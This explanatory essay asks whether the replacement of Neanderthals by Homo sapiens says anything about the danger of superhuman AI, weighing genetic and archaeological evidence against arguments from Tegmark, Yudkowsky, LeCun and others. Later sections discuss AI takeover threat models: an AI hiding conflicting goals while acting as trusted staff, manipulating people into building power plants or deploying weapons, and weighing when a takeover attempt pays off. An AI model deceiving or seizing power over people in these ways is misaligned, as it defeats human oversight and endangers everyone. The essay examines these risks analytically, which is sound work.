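# What a small cognitive gap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens implies about the danger of superhuman AI

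## The replacement of the Neanderthals and the two lessons drawn from it

The Neanderthals were humans who lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* reached Europe, and researchers have long debated why only *Homo sapiens* remains. The case has also entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), as an example of two kinds of intelligent, tool-making beings who shared territory until one was gone. Some writers treat it as a warning about machines more capable than people. Others think we can learn little about such machines from it, because Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had such similar minds.

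### The Neanderthals and their numbers

In 1856, quarry workers in Germany's Neander Valley found the skeleton that gave the Neanderthals their name. Nowell (2023), in *Rethinking Neandertals*, dates their last common ancestor with *Homo sapiens* to between 770,000 and 550,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa, and a recognisable Neanderthal line began to emerge in Europe before 400,000 years ago. Neanderthals eventually lived as far apart as northwestern Europe, the Levant and southern Siberia. They hunted large animals, including elephants, and cooked lentils and other plants. They also twisted fibre into cord, buried some of their dead, and made glue from birch bark by an underground process that required limiting the flow of oxygen.

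There were never many Neanderthals. Geneticists usually express the size of an ancient population as an effective size, roughly the number of breeding individuals that would account for the genetic diversity in the surviving DNA. This is normally well below the actual number of individuals. Li, Comi and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans over the past 200,000 years*, found that some of the Neanderthals' apparent diversity came from DNA they had acquired from *Homo sapiens* in much earlier encounters. Correcting for this lowered the estimated effective size from about 3,400 to about 2,400 (Fuller-Wright, *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*).

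The size of the Neanderthal population is much less certain. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a modelling study of the transition in Spain and Portugal, cites three estimates of the total: 5,000 to 70,000, 30,000 to 54,000, and 75,000 to 150,000. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of thirty, but even the highest is no more than the population of a modest modern city.

In some places, Neanderthals also lived in very small groups. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure among Neandertals* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) reports the genome of a man who lived in southern Siberia about 110,000 years ago. The two copies of his genome, one from each parent, differed at about 1.2 of every 10,000 positions, compared with 6 to 8 in early *Homo sapiens*. In about a quarter of his genome, the two copies were identical over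 long stretches because his parents were related. A local population of fewer than 50 best fit such data.

Not all Neanderthals fit this picture, and they were not necessarily in slow genetic decline. The last Neanderthals of Europe had little genetic diversity after a major turnover left them all descended from one population (University of Tübingen, *Europe's Late Neanderthals descended from a single population*, 2026). But *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026), which covers 27 individuals from Belgium and France, reports no sign of mating between close relatives and no build-up of harmful mutations over time. Benjamin Peter, a geneticist on that project, told Day (*The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, 2026) that this population did not seem to be dying out. The evidence that Neanderthals were few is therefore much stronger than the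 evidence that their population was already failing when *Homo sapiens* arrived.

### The arrival of *Homo sapiens* and the overlap

The earliest possible trace of *Homo sapiens* in western Europe is a milk tooth about 54,000 years old from Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southeastern France. Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago* that nobody has dated the tooth directly or confirmed its species from DNA. They have firmer evidence from Ranis, in Germany, where they identified *Homo sapiens* from mitochondrial DNA in bones. The oldest layer there with the kind of tools found with the bones goes back as far as 47,500 years. Neanderthals were still living in southwestern Europe some 42,000 years ago.

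Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, found that the pioneers at Ranis belonged to the same population as a woman from Zlatý kůň, in Czechia. This population numbered around 300 and died out despite having the minds of *Homo sapiens*, leaving no detectable ancestry in later peoples. A more lasting settlement of western Europe began only about 42,000 years ago.

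The most familiar estimate of how long the two populations overlapped is 2,600 to 5,400 years (about 95 percent probability), or between 90 and 190 generations of 29 years each. It comes from *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance*, by Higham, Douka and colleagues (2014). They obtained 196 radiocarbon dates from 40 sites between Spain and Russia, using improved methods to remove the younger carbon that had made many earlier samples look too recent. They combined these dates with the order of the layers at each site in a statistical model. The Mousterian, the Neanderthals' stone-tool tradition, had ended across the sampled area by some point between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago. They estimated the overlap by comparing the end of the Neanderthal record with the start of the Uluzzian, a tool tradition of Italy and Greece, at Cavallo Cave in southern Italy.

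That calculation depends on knowing who made which tools. Higham and colleagues attributed the Uluzzian to *Homo sapiens* based on milk teeth from Cavallo. Wil Roebroeks, an archaeologist at Leiden University, cautioned in the Associated Press' *Neanderthals and humans had 'ample time' to mix* (2014) that researchers had not conclusively tied such tools to particular hominins. The probability range accounts for uncertainty in the dates but not for the chance that the attribution is wrong.

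Later studies have both shortened and lengthened the estimate, partly because they cover different areas. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens and Neandertals*, looked only at France and northern Spain, with ten Neanderthal fossils from France and Belgium as a check. They recalibrated 66 radiocarbon dates to allow for a period, between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, when the radiocarbon clock ran almost twice as fast as normal. Because archaeologists are unlikely to find the first or last trace of a population, the study also used the spacing of known finds to estimate how much earlier each population arrived and how much later it disappeared. This gave an overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years. For Europe as a whole, Sümer and colleagues put the overlap at 5,000 years or more. The tooth from Mandrin, if it belongs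 to *Homo sapiens*, would extend it to about 14,000 years, though there is no sign of continuous settlement in France for most of that time.

The overlap for Europe as a whole runs from the first arrival of *Homo sapiens* anywhere to the last disappearance of Neanderthals anywhere, so it also covers places where the two may never have met. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity*, divided Europe into 16 regions and dated the change in each. In four of them, including Britain, Neanderthal tools ended before those of *Homo sapiens* began. Along the lower Danube, the two traditions overlapped for at least 4,800 years. Regional figures are therefore a better starting point for estimating how quickly one population gave way to the other.

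### Interbreeding

Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had children together, and most living people have some Neanderthal ancestry. Sümer and colleagues put the share at 2 to 3 percent for people outside Africa, while the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024) puts it at 1 to 2 percent. African genomes contain less, close to 0.5 percent by the estimate in Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals* (2026).

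Geneticists can also estimate when the interbreeding happened. Each generation breaks inherited stretches of DNA into shorter pieces, so the length of the Neanderthal pieces in a genome indicates how many generations have passed since the mixing. In *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024) applied this method to more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and inferred a single extended period of interbreeding that began about 50,000 years ago and lasted about 7,000 years. Sümer and colleagues estimated a similar date, 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

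DNA also passed from *Homo sapiens* to Neanderthals, but much earlier. Li and colleagues estimate that 2.5 to 3.7 percent of the Neanderthal genome came from contacts with *Homo sapiens* more than 100,000 years ago. The 27 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France show no recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry, although *Homo sapiens* had by then reached the same part of Europe. Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London suggested to Day that Neanderthal groups were losing fertile members to *Homo sapiens* groups and getting none back. Joshua Akey, who led the study by Li and colleagues, prefers to avoid the word "extinction" and holds that the Neanderthals were "largely absorbed".

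The genetic evidence shows that absorption occurred but leaves unclear how much of the Neanderthals' disappearance it explains. A 2 percent share of Neanderthal DNA could come from a modest number of Neanderthals joining a small founding population. Natural selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA, so today's percentage doesn't directly measure how many people changed groups. The lack of recent *Homo sapiens* DNA in late Neanderthals fits a one-way flow of people, but it would also fit two populations that seldom met in that region.

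### Replacement, ability and the size of a gap

"Replacement" here means the disappearance of the Neanderthals as a distinct population and the spread of *Homo sapiens* over their range, whatever the cause. *Homo sapiens* may have killed them. They may also have died out because their competitors took more of the food and raised more children, or because a run of bad winters wiped out groups that were too small to recover. They could also have been absorbed, without anyone dying early, if enough of them had children with their neighbours. Several of these causes could have operated together, or in different regions. Nowell's review lists many proposed causes, while *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* argues that small numbers alone might have been enough.

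"Cognitive gap" means the average difference in inborn mental ability between two populations or kinds of agent, apart from any difference in tools, knowledge or numbers. A baby born in 1500 and a baby born today have much the same inborn abilities, yet today's adult has antibiotics, engines and the written work of five centuries to draw on. Similarly, *Homo sapiens* might have had better weapons or wider networks of allies than the Neanderthals without being any cleverer. Slightly abler minds may also have been the reason for the better weapons. The size of the gap remains open to dispute partly because archaeologists have to infer ability from its products.

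Researchers often measure differences of this sort in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) describes how widely a population spreads around its average, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If the men of one country average 175 centimetres in height with an SD of 7, about two-thirds of them stand between 168 and 182 centimetres. If the men of a second country average 178.5 centimetres with the same SD, the gap between the countries is half an SD. A randomly chosen man from the second country would be taller than a randomly chosen man from the first only about 64 percent of the time. But about 6.7 percent of men in the second country would exceed 189 centimetres, against 2.3 percent in the first. A small gap between averages can therefore make exceptional individuals nearly three times as common in one population as in another, even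 when the two largely overlap.

### The two arguments

According to the small-edge argument, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had similar minds, with *Homo sapiens* perhaps slightly ahead, and over many generations that slight advantage was enough for *Homo sapiens* to take over the whole Neanderthal range. Superhuman AI, meaning AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at most of the cognitive tasks that matter for gaining and using power, would have a far larger advantage over people. On this argument, people should therefore expect that advantage to be even more dangerous.

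The near-equality argument draws the opposite lesson from the same similarity. In a 2026 comparison of brains, reported in Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, Tom Schoenemann and colleagues concluded that any inborn difference in ability was probably very small. If the two species were that close, something other than intelligence must have decided the outcome, such as population size or the absorption of Neanderthals into Homo sapiens populations. The replacement then offers little guidance on what happens when one side is much more intelligent than the other.

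The near-equality argument is a reason to give the Neanderthal case little weight in judging the danger of superhuman AI, not a reason to think the danger is smaller. Evidence should change someone's estimate of a risk only if its likelihood depends on whether the risk is high or low. Suppose someone puts the chance that superhuman AI would be disastrous for people at 20 percent, on grounds unrelated to Neanderthals. If the near-equality argument is right, the replacement was about equally likely whether or not large cognitive gaps are dangerous, so the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Someone who had raised it from 20 to 30 percent because of the Neanderthals should go back to 20. Going below 20 would take other evidence, such as a case in which a far more capable population lived beside a weaker one for a long time and left it secure.

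## The argument that a small edge was enough, so a large gap is more dangerous

In October 2025, several Nobel laureates and other public figures called for a ban on superintelligent AI until experts agree that it can be developed safely. A week later Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and head of the Future of Life Institute, said in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* that he was concerned because intelligence gives power. Tigers are stronger than people, he said, but people keep them in zoos because people are smarter. He added that *Homo sapiens* was also smarter than the Neanderthals, and "that's why things didn't go so well for them".

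Tegmark also spoke of lions, which cannot understand how a rifle works, and of a kind of rhinoceros that people wiped out within the last few decades. He asked listeners to think of superintelligence as a new species rather than another technology like the internet. These animals are so far behind people mentally that comparisons with them cannot show how small an advantage can be and still matter, though a comparison with Neanderthals might.

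### Who won, and by how much

Tegmark's point is that the smarter species won. He did not say how much smarter it was, and his point would hold even if the gap had been as wide as the one between people and tigers. Other accounts add that the gap was small. *A new species prepares to be born*, an article about AI in The Day, describes the newcomers to Ice Age Europe as "just a few degrees smarter" than the Neanderthals, who disappeared anyway.

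A single win by the smarter species is weak evidence that intelligence decides which species survives. The smarter species would win every time if intelligence always decided the outcome, but it would still win about half the time by luck if intelligence had no effect. Seeing it win once can therefore do no more than double the odds that intelligence is decisive, which would move someone who started at 50 percent to about 67 percent.

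Even that modest step requires separate evidence that *Homo sapiens* was smarter. In *Networks and Neanderthals*, Longrich describes superior intelligence as the intuitive and widely accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance, but finds surprisingly little evidence for it. Anyone who infers from the disappearance that the Neanderthals were less intelligent is assuming what needs to be shown.

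If a slight cognitive edge was enough for Homo sapiens to replace Neanderthals, then intelligence matters a great deal in this kind of contest. Evidence that Neanderthals were clever makes the lesson more worrying, because it suggests that an even smaller edge was enough. But the smaller the edge, the harder it is to believe that it decided the outcome, rather than population size or luck, and if there was no edge at all, the argument fails.

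### The argument in three premises

Written out, the small-edge argument runs as follows:

1. Under the conditions in which *Homo sapiens* met the Neanderthals, a small cognitive edge was enough for replacement.
2. A larger edge is never less decisive than a smaller one under the same conditions.
3. Superhuman AI and people would meet under conditions that are similar in the ways that matter.

If all three are true, superhuman AI's edge would be enough for it to displace people, since that edge is larger.

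Let P(g, c) be the probability that the more capable side displaces the other, where g is the cognitive gap and c is everything else that matters, including numbers, tools, territory and what each side wants. Let g₀ and c₀ be the gap and conditions in the Neanderthal case. The first premise implies that P(g₀, c₀) is high, say 0.8. The second implies that P(g, c₀) is at least 0.8 for every gap larger than g₀. The third implies that moving from c₀ to the conditions in which people would face AI does not lower the probability much. Together, the premises imply that the probability of a superhuman AI displacing people is about 0.8 or more.

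The argument doesn't depend on how steeply the benefits of intelligence rise. The probability might level off at 0.8 just beyond g₀ or climb to 0.99, but it is at least 0.8 either way. This is a strength, because nobody has a scale of intelligence that covers both Neanderthals and machines. Diminishing returns also don't refute the argument, because they make each further gain smaller without lowering the probability.

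The premises show only that a large gap is *at least as* dangerous as a small one. The usual claim that it is more dangerous also assumes that the curve is still rising beyond g₀. If a small edge already made replacement almost certain, a larger edge could hardly make it more likely, though it might make it faster.

Saying that the edge was "enough" also implies that it helped cause the replacement. *Homo sapiens* might have taken over Europe with the same minds as the Neanderthals, by outnumbering them. P(g₀, c₀) and P(0, c₀) would then both be high, and the edge in intelligence would have contributed nothing. The case would carry over to AI only if AI had a similar advantage in numbers. For the argument to be about intelligence, replacement must have been clearly less likely without the gap.

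### Small differences over many generations

Some people who study Neanderthals support the claim that a small edge mattered. Naomichi Ogihara, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Tokyo, co-authored a 2018 study that estimated the size of brain regions from skull shape. It found that Neanderthals had, on average, a smaller cerebellum than early *Homo sapiens*. The cerebellum contributes to language processing and memory, and the team suggested that the difference might have given *Homo sapiens* an advantage. Schoenemann and colleagues concluded in 2026 that any gap was very small. Ogihara responded in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a small average difference "could have evolutionary significance over many generations".

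Schoenemann suspects that genetic swamping, the absorption of Neanderthals through interbreeding, explains most of their disappearance. Ogihara accepts that it explains part of it, but thinks a complete explanation must also include a gap in intelligence, even a minuscule one.

The argument relies on compounding, in which a population that is very slightly better at finding food or keeping children alive gains a little more ground in every generation. According to IFLScience's *Neanderthals were likely just as smart as us*, however, the few thousand years of overlap were too short for so small an advantage to have been enough.

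Ogihara's view makes the first premise plausible but doesn't establish it, because he said only that a small difference *could* matter. He also spoke of "cognitive or behavioral tendencies", which covers more than ability. If *Homo sapiens* were more inclined to travel or to deal with strangers, that might have helped them even if they were no cleverer, and it would be a poor guide to what cleverer machines could do.

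*Homo sapiens* did not always prevail. The pioneers at Ranis died out, and Neanderthals survived for tens of thousands of years after their early contacts with *Homo sapiens*. The comparison is imperfect, because those early *Homo sapiens* may have had somewhat different minds from later ones. But if *Homo sapiens* had an edge throughout, it was enough only when other conditions also favoured them.

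### Whether people and AI would meet on similar terms

The second premise is easier to defend if "decisive" means that the stronger side gets its way when both sides want the same thing, whether or not the weaker side dies out. The premise seems almost self-evident because an abler population can do everything a less able one can and more, but a larger gap doesn't always lead to extinction. Chimpanzees are much further behind people than Neanderthals were, and they still exist, partly because they and people have mostly not needed the same things. Tegmark's tigers are also alive, but they are kept in cages, which would be a bad outcome for people too.

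The third premise is harder to defend. Erich Grunewald and Matthew Barnett argued about it in July 2024, in comments on an online essay called *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Barnett had given several reasons to doubt that AI systems would seize the world by force:

- War is costly, and everyone under threat has a strong motive to fight back.
- An attempt might fail and bring heavy penalties.
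- An AI could instead sell its work and grow rich lawfully, which would get it much of what it wanted.
- AI systems would not form a single bloc, so future wars would probably set some people and AIs against other people and AIs.

Grunewald replied that much the same was true of *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. Fighting Neanderthals was dangerous and took effort, and they had strong reasons to resist. *Homo sapiens* could have traded with them peacefully instead. No single person commanded *Homo sapiens*, who probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals still went extinct, which he attributed largely to the actions of *Homo sapiens*. He added that, as with *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals, AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and other resources, and might far outnumber people and multiply faster.

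The small-edge argument is most persuasive in the form that doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover. The essay that started the exchange is largely about what would lead an AI to attempt one. Unless an AI could take over easily and by many different routes, its choice would depend on how bad failure would be for it and how good its peaceful options were. There is no sign that *Homo sapiens* ever made such a choice about the Neanderthals. Groups of *Homo sapiens* hunted, moved and raised children, and after some thousands of years the Neanderthals were gone. If a slight edge in ordinary competition can have that result, an AI's reluctance to risk an open attack is less reassuring than it sounds.

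In reply, Barnett agreed that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one, but he denied that this happens *by default* when the more intelligent population doesn't share the other's values. He also considered the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent "rather weak".

Barnett is right that one case can't establish a default. In the notation above, a single replacement shows that P(g₀, c₀) is above zero, but it is far from enough to show that the probability is 0.8. The weaker claim, that replacement can happen, still matters because people take precautions against many things that happen only sometimes. Barnett himself agreed that AI is risky, and Grunewald called the analogy imperfect and offered it as one reason among several.

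Neanderthals lived in scattered bands with stone tools, while people today have a global economy and enormous military power. The Day acknowledges these advantages but suggests that they could make people more vulnerable. It argues that complex systems are fragile and that rival countries would keep investing in AI even as it became a threat. It also compares AI taking most jobs to another species hunting all the prey before people woke up. These may be good reasons to worry, but they are drawn from modern society. They would be just as strong if the Neanderthals had never existed, so they do little to show that the two situations are alike.

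### Yudkowsky's argument from the evolution of the brain

The small-edge argument assumes that AI's advantage over people would be large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave reasons to expect this, also drawn from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what would happen if an AI used its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He compared the process to a nuclear reaction. Progress accelerates if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and soon peters out if it leads to less than one.

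Part of Yudkowsky's case for acceleration is that hominin evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. If better brains had become steadily harder to produce, each advance should have taken much longer than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin with a much smaller brain. Yudkowsky conceded that this is hard to quantify and that named fossils are arbitrary markers. He relied on a general impression from brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires that progress was steady or slightly accelerating.

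He also considered the brain's energy use, which in humans is about 20 percent of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If more thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk after such improvements, leaving the spare energy for something like the immune system. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have kept helping people survive and have children by enough to outweigh the energy it used.

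Yudkowsky uses a standard result from genetics to answer the objection that natural selection on intelligence grew much stronger over time and hid the falling returns. The chance that a helpful new mutation spreads through a whole population is about twice the advantage it gives. The time it takes, in generations, is about twice the natural logarithm of the population size, divided by the advantage. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance drops to 0.06 percent and the time rises to about 87,500 generations, or 2.5 million years at 29 years per generation. If improvements to the brain had become that slight, its evolution would have almost stopped.

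Natural selection did all this through small random changes. An AI could redesign itself deliberately and use each improvement to make the next, so Yudkowsky expected it to pull far ahead of people. In 2013 he wrote that whether a powerful AI turned out well or badly would depend on its goals, so he did not think a large lead was bad in itself. By 2025 he was arguing, with Nate Soares, that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

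Some critics doubt that the trend from apes to people could continue. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern people a step from zero to one that can't be repeated. Yudkowsky had already considered a similar objection, that much of the difference came from a single gain, the ability to build up knowledge across generations. He answered that people may have only just crossed that threshold, and that minds able to copy themselves and pass on whole skills would build up knowledge far more efficiently than people do with speech and writing. He also pointed out that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which would be strange if the big step was already over.

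Whoever is right about that, Yudkowsky's evidence has little bearing on the Neanderthals. It covers the millions of years over which apelike ancestors became people, while Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* separated only in the last 770,000 years or so. Neanderthal brains grew as large as those of living people, and perhaps larger. Yudkowsky noted this and concluded that there was no strong selection for bigger brains in very recent evolution. In a footnote he added that the benefits of further intelligence or brain size may have levelled off. So for the period most relevant to the Neanderthal case, his own evidence tends to support flatter returns.

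This does not prove that the two species were equally able. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between chimpanzees and people mostly to how their brains work and much less to brain size. *Homo sapiens* could likewise have had a better-wired brain of the same size, though we can't tell from the growth of the brain whether they did.

Yudkowsky also acknowledged that in some contests, being slightly better wins a much larger reward. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny lead can result in many more children. He thought these rewards should count for less when predicting what AI could do, because an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better. Two populations competing for the same valleys may have been in such a contest, with a narrow lead eventually winning the whole territory. That would support the small-edge argument, which is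 about who prevails and does not assume steep returns to intelligence. But it would also mean that the scale of *Homo sapiens*' success does not show how much more a slightly better mind can do.

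## The argument that near-equal minds show intelligence did not decide the outcome

The near-equality argument starts from the similarity between the two species' minds. Suppose two chess players are almost equal in skill, but one starts with an extra rook. That player will probably win, and we would credit the win to the rook, even if the player were also very slightly better. *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals differed in several ways besides intelligence, probably including population size. If the difference in intelligence was tiny and one of the other differences was large, the large one is more likely to have caused the replacement of the Neanderthals.

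But the game gives no reason to think that skill is unimportant in chess. A grandmaster can start a rook down against a beginner and still win. The modest version of the near-equality argument is only that we can learn little from the Neanderthals about what happens when one side is far more intelligent. Some sceptics about AI risk go further and argue that intelligence does not bring dominance, so superhuman AI is less dangerous than many people fear. They need other evidence, because a contest between near-equals doesn't test the effect of a wide gap.

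### What a contest between near-equals can reveal

Some invented numbers make the modest version more exact. Suppose that two populations match in everything except intelligence, so that each would have an even chance of prevailing if their minds were identical. Suppose also that each SD of extra intelligence multiplies the abler population's odds by a fixed factor. If intelligence matters little, the factor might be 1.2. If it matters a great deal, the factor might be 20. The abler population's chance of prevailing would then be:

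| Gap in intelligence | If the factor is 1.2 | If the factor is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| 1 SD | 54.5% | 95.2% |
| 5 SD | 71.3% | over 99.9% |

The two assumptions give very different predictions for a gap of 5 SD but nearly the same prediction for a gap of 0.1 SD. Someone who initially thought them equally likely, and then learned that a population with a 0.1 SD lead had prevailed, should raise their probability for the larger factor from 50 to about 53 percent. If the lead had been 1 SD, they should raise it to 64 percent.

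A defender of the small-edge argument can answer that each SD of advantage might multiply the odds of replacement by far more than 20. For a lead of 0.1 SD to make replacement 95 percent likely, each full SD would have to multiply the odds by about six trillion. Compounding could produce a factor that large, since multiplying the odds by about 1.34 in each of a hundred generations gives roughly the same figure. Similar minds therefore make the case uninformative only if small advantages did not compound in this way.

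A population's size is also harder to separate from its intelligence than a rook is from a chess player's skill. People who were slightly better at finding food could have raised more children, in which case their greater numbers would have come partly from their intelligence. The near-equality argument works only if the greater numbers had some other source, such as a larger homeland in Africa.

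### Less intelligent species that wiped out others

Some sceptics use the history of extinctions to support the ambitious view. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive less intelligent ones extinct. The four work on AI and neuroscience at universities in Montreal and at Google. They accept that people have wiped out less intelligent species, but they know of no nonhuman species that has done so.

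Less intelligent species have sometimes harmed more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared, including many that were probably more intelligent than plants.

The plants are a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence always decides which species survives. But the fact that they could do damage without intelligence does not show that intelligence adds nothing. They also offer little comfort about AI, since they did their damage without any aim.

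The obvious example of a wide cognitive gap is the one between *Homo sapiens* and other animals. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, an online post, points out that large mammals disappeared from one landmass after another soon after people arrived. The author doubts that climate was the main cause, because animals in the Americas had survived many similar climate changes without major losses. Africa lost far fewer species, which the post suggests is because its large animals had evolved alongside people.

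We can learn more about wide gaps from these animals than from the Neanderthals. People were as far ahead of Africa's elephants as of America's mammoths, yet the elephants survived. A wide gap was evidently most dangerous where the weaker side had no time to adapt. The author hopes people could adapt to AI as it develops, though Africa's animals had far longer to get used to people than anyone expects us to have with AI.

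A commenter on the post added that *Homo sapiens* is the last survivor of perhaps a dozen humanlike species and had outcompeted all the others. The commenter listed *Ardipithecus* among the species whose fate people might share. The claim about competition is overstated, because *Ardipithecus* vanished millions of years before *Homo sapiens* existed.

### Whether AI would need people

Richards and colleagues also describe three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for the same resources, hunting or consuming too many of the other species, or changing the climate or habitat until the other can't survive. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI systems with energy, chips and raw materials, so the two don't compete. AI can't physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on what people choose to build. They expect a superintelligent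 AI to preserve people because it would depend on them, as people depend on plants for oxygen.

They would change their minds if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres without human help, because a superintelligent AI might then decide that people were a waste of resources. They think such automation is a long way off and expect people to have a chance to intervene at each major step towards it. They would also be alarmed if governments built autonomous weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the AI controlling them was superintelligent.

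In the notation of the small-edge argument, all of this concerns the conditions, c, not the gap, g. *Homo sapiens* never relied on Neanderthals to keep their fires burning. If AI does rely on people, that difference matters, and the argument's third premise fails for as long as the reliance lasts. This would hold even if the Neanderthals had been far less intelligent than *Homo sapiens*. The essay's best point therefore does not bear on whether intelligence brings dominance.

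An AI's dependence on people would also give them only limited protection. People need plants for oxygen and still clear forests. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but it could do that without leaving people in charge. Richards and colleagues recognise that such an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend training and software like those now used against phishing, but these would be less reliable against a more intelligent AI.

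Population size is another difference in conditions. A RAND Corporation scientist wrote in Scientific American about a project that started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to be conclusively an extinction threat. Neanderthals were also adaptable and dispersed, but they were never plentiful. If a large population is what saves a species, people today are in a much better position than Neanderthals were.

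### LeCun on intelligence and dominance

In a social media post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, complained that the debate about AI wrongly equates intelligence with dominance. Even among people, he wrote, the smartest are not the ones who dominate. He considered the drive to dominate a separate trait, found in social animals such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves but not in orangutans, which are also clever.

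LeCun expected engineers to build AI that resembled very clever staff with no wish to lead. In another post, which Dupré quoted in Futurism, LeCun asked why people should feel threatened by being in charge of machines smarter than they are, when political and business leaders already have smarter advisers. He had made a similar case in 2019 with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. According to Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*, they argued that intelligence helps to reach a goal but doesn't supply one. They said people associate intelligence with dominance because it helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, but AI has no such history.

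Critics replied that an AI could come into conflict with people without any drive to dominate them, just as people who poison the ants in their kitchen don't usually do it because they enjoy dominating ants. The critics took having a goal to mean preferring some states of the world to others and acting on that preference. If an AI and a group of people have incompatible goals in this sense, they are in conflict even if neither enjoys ruling.

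On this reply, LeCun's picture holds only if the AI's goals never seriously conflict with people's, which safety researchers are trying to achieve and can't yet guarantee. Good behaviour wouldn't show that the goals are compatible. Being useful is a good way to be given authority, and some dictators began as trusted subordinates, so an AI with conflicting goals might act like ideal staff for years.

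Anyone who accepts the near-equality argument should also be wary of LeCun's example of presidents and their advisers. An adviser may be a standard deviation or two smarter than a president, a small gap compared with the one between people and superhuman AI. If the gap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens was too small for us to learn much from it, the same is true of this one. The example is evidence against the idea that every slight lead in intelligence brings overwhelming power, since otherwise the smartest people would rule everywhere. But advisers work under laws and can lose their jobs, and their lead doesn't compound over a hundred generations.

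LeCun makes a stronger argument when he separates intelligence from the desire to dominate. That distinction gives some reason to hope that conflict won't arise, but no reason to think that people would do well if it did.

### Capability and motive

The difference between what an AI could do and what it would choose to do also comes up throughout Barnett and Grunewald's exchange about Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Barnett's main reasons for doubting a violent takeover concern whether an AI would want to attack, not how intelligent it would be.

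Barnett (2023) expected AI to eventually become vastly smarter than people and able to defeat all of them combined, but he still didn't think that a catastrophe would necessarily follow. He wrote this in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, where he asked for the best statement of the effective altruism (EA) movement's case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI so that he could criticise it.

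Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the reasoning that usually supports the view Barnett opposed, that the less intelligent side dies out by default. The argument is that agents with a wide variety of goals will be motivated to seek power, and that AI systems that do so will disempower humanity. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* collects several objections. One, which Thorstad had made in 2023, is that more power would help almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, to get what it wants, but it doesn't follow that the agent is disposed to disempower humanity. Dmitri Gallow similarly said that being a billionaire might help him to pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

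Capability and motive still affect each other. Suppose an AI values its best peaceful option at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. A more capable AI might have a 99 percent chance, which would be enough. But Barnett argued that as takeover becomes easier, the gain from it over compromise may shrink. A party that would obviously win a war can often get most of what it wants by negotiating. If greater capability also raised the value of the peaceful option to 99.5, a 99 percent chance of success would no longer be enough.

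A wider gap could therefore make an attack less likely. The second premise of the small-edge argument is that a larger edge is never less decisive. This example would be an exception if "decisive" means that the stronger side removes the weaker by force, but not if it means that the stronger side gets its way, since the AI gets nearly everything it wants without fighting.

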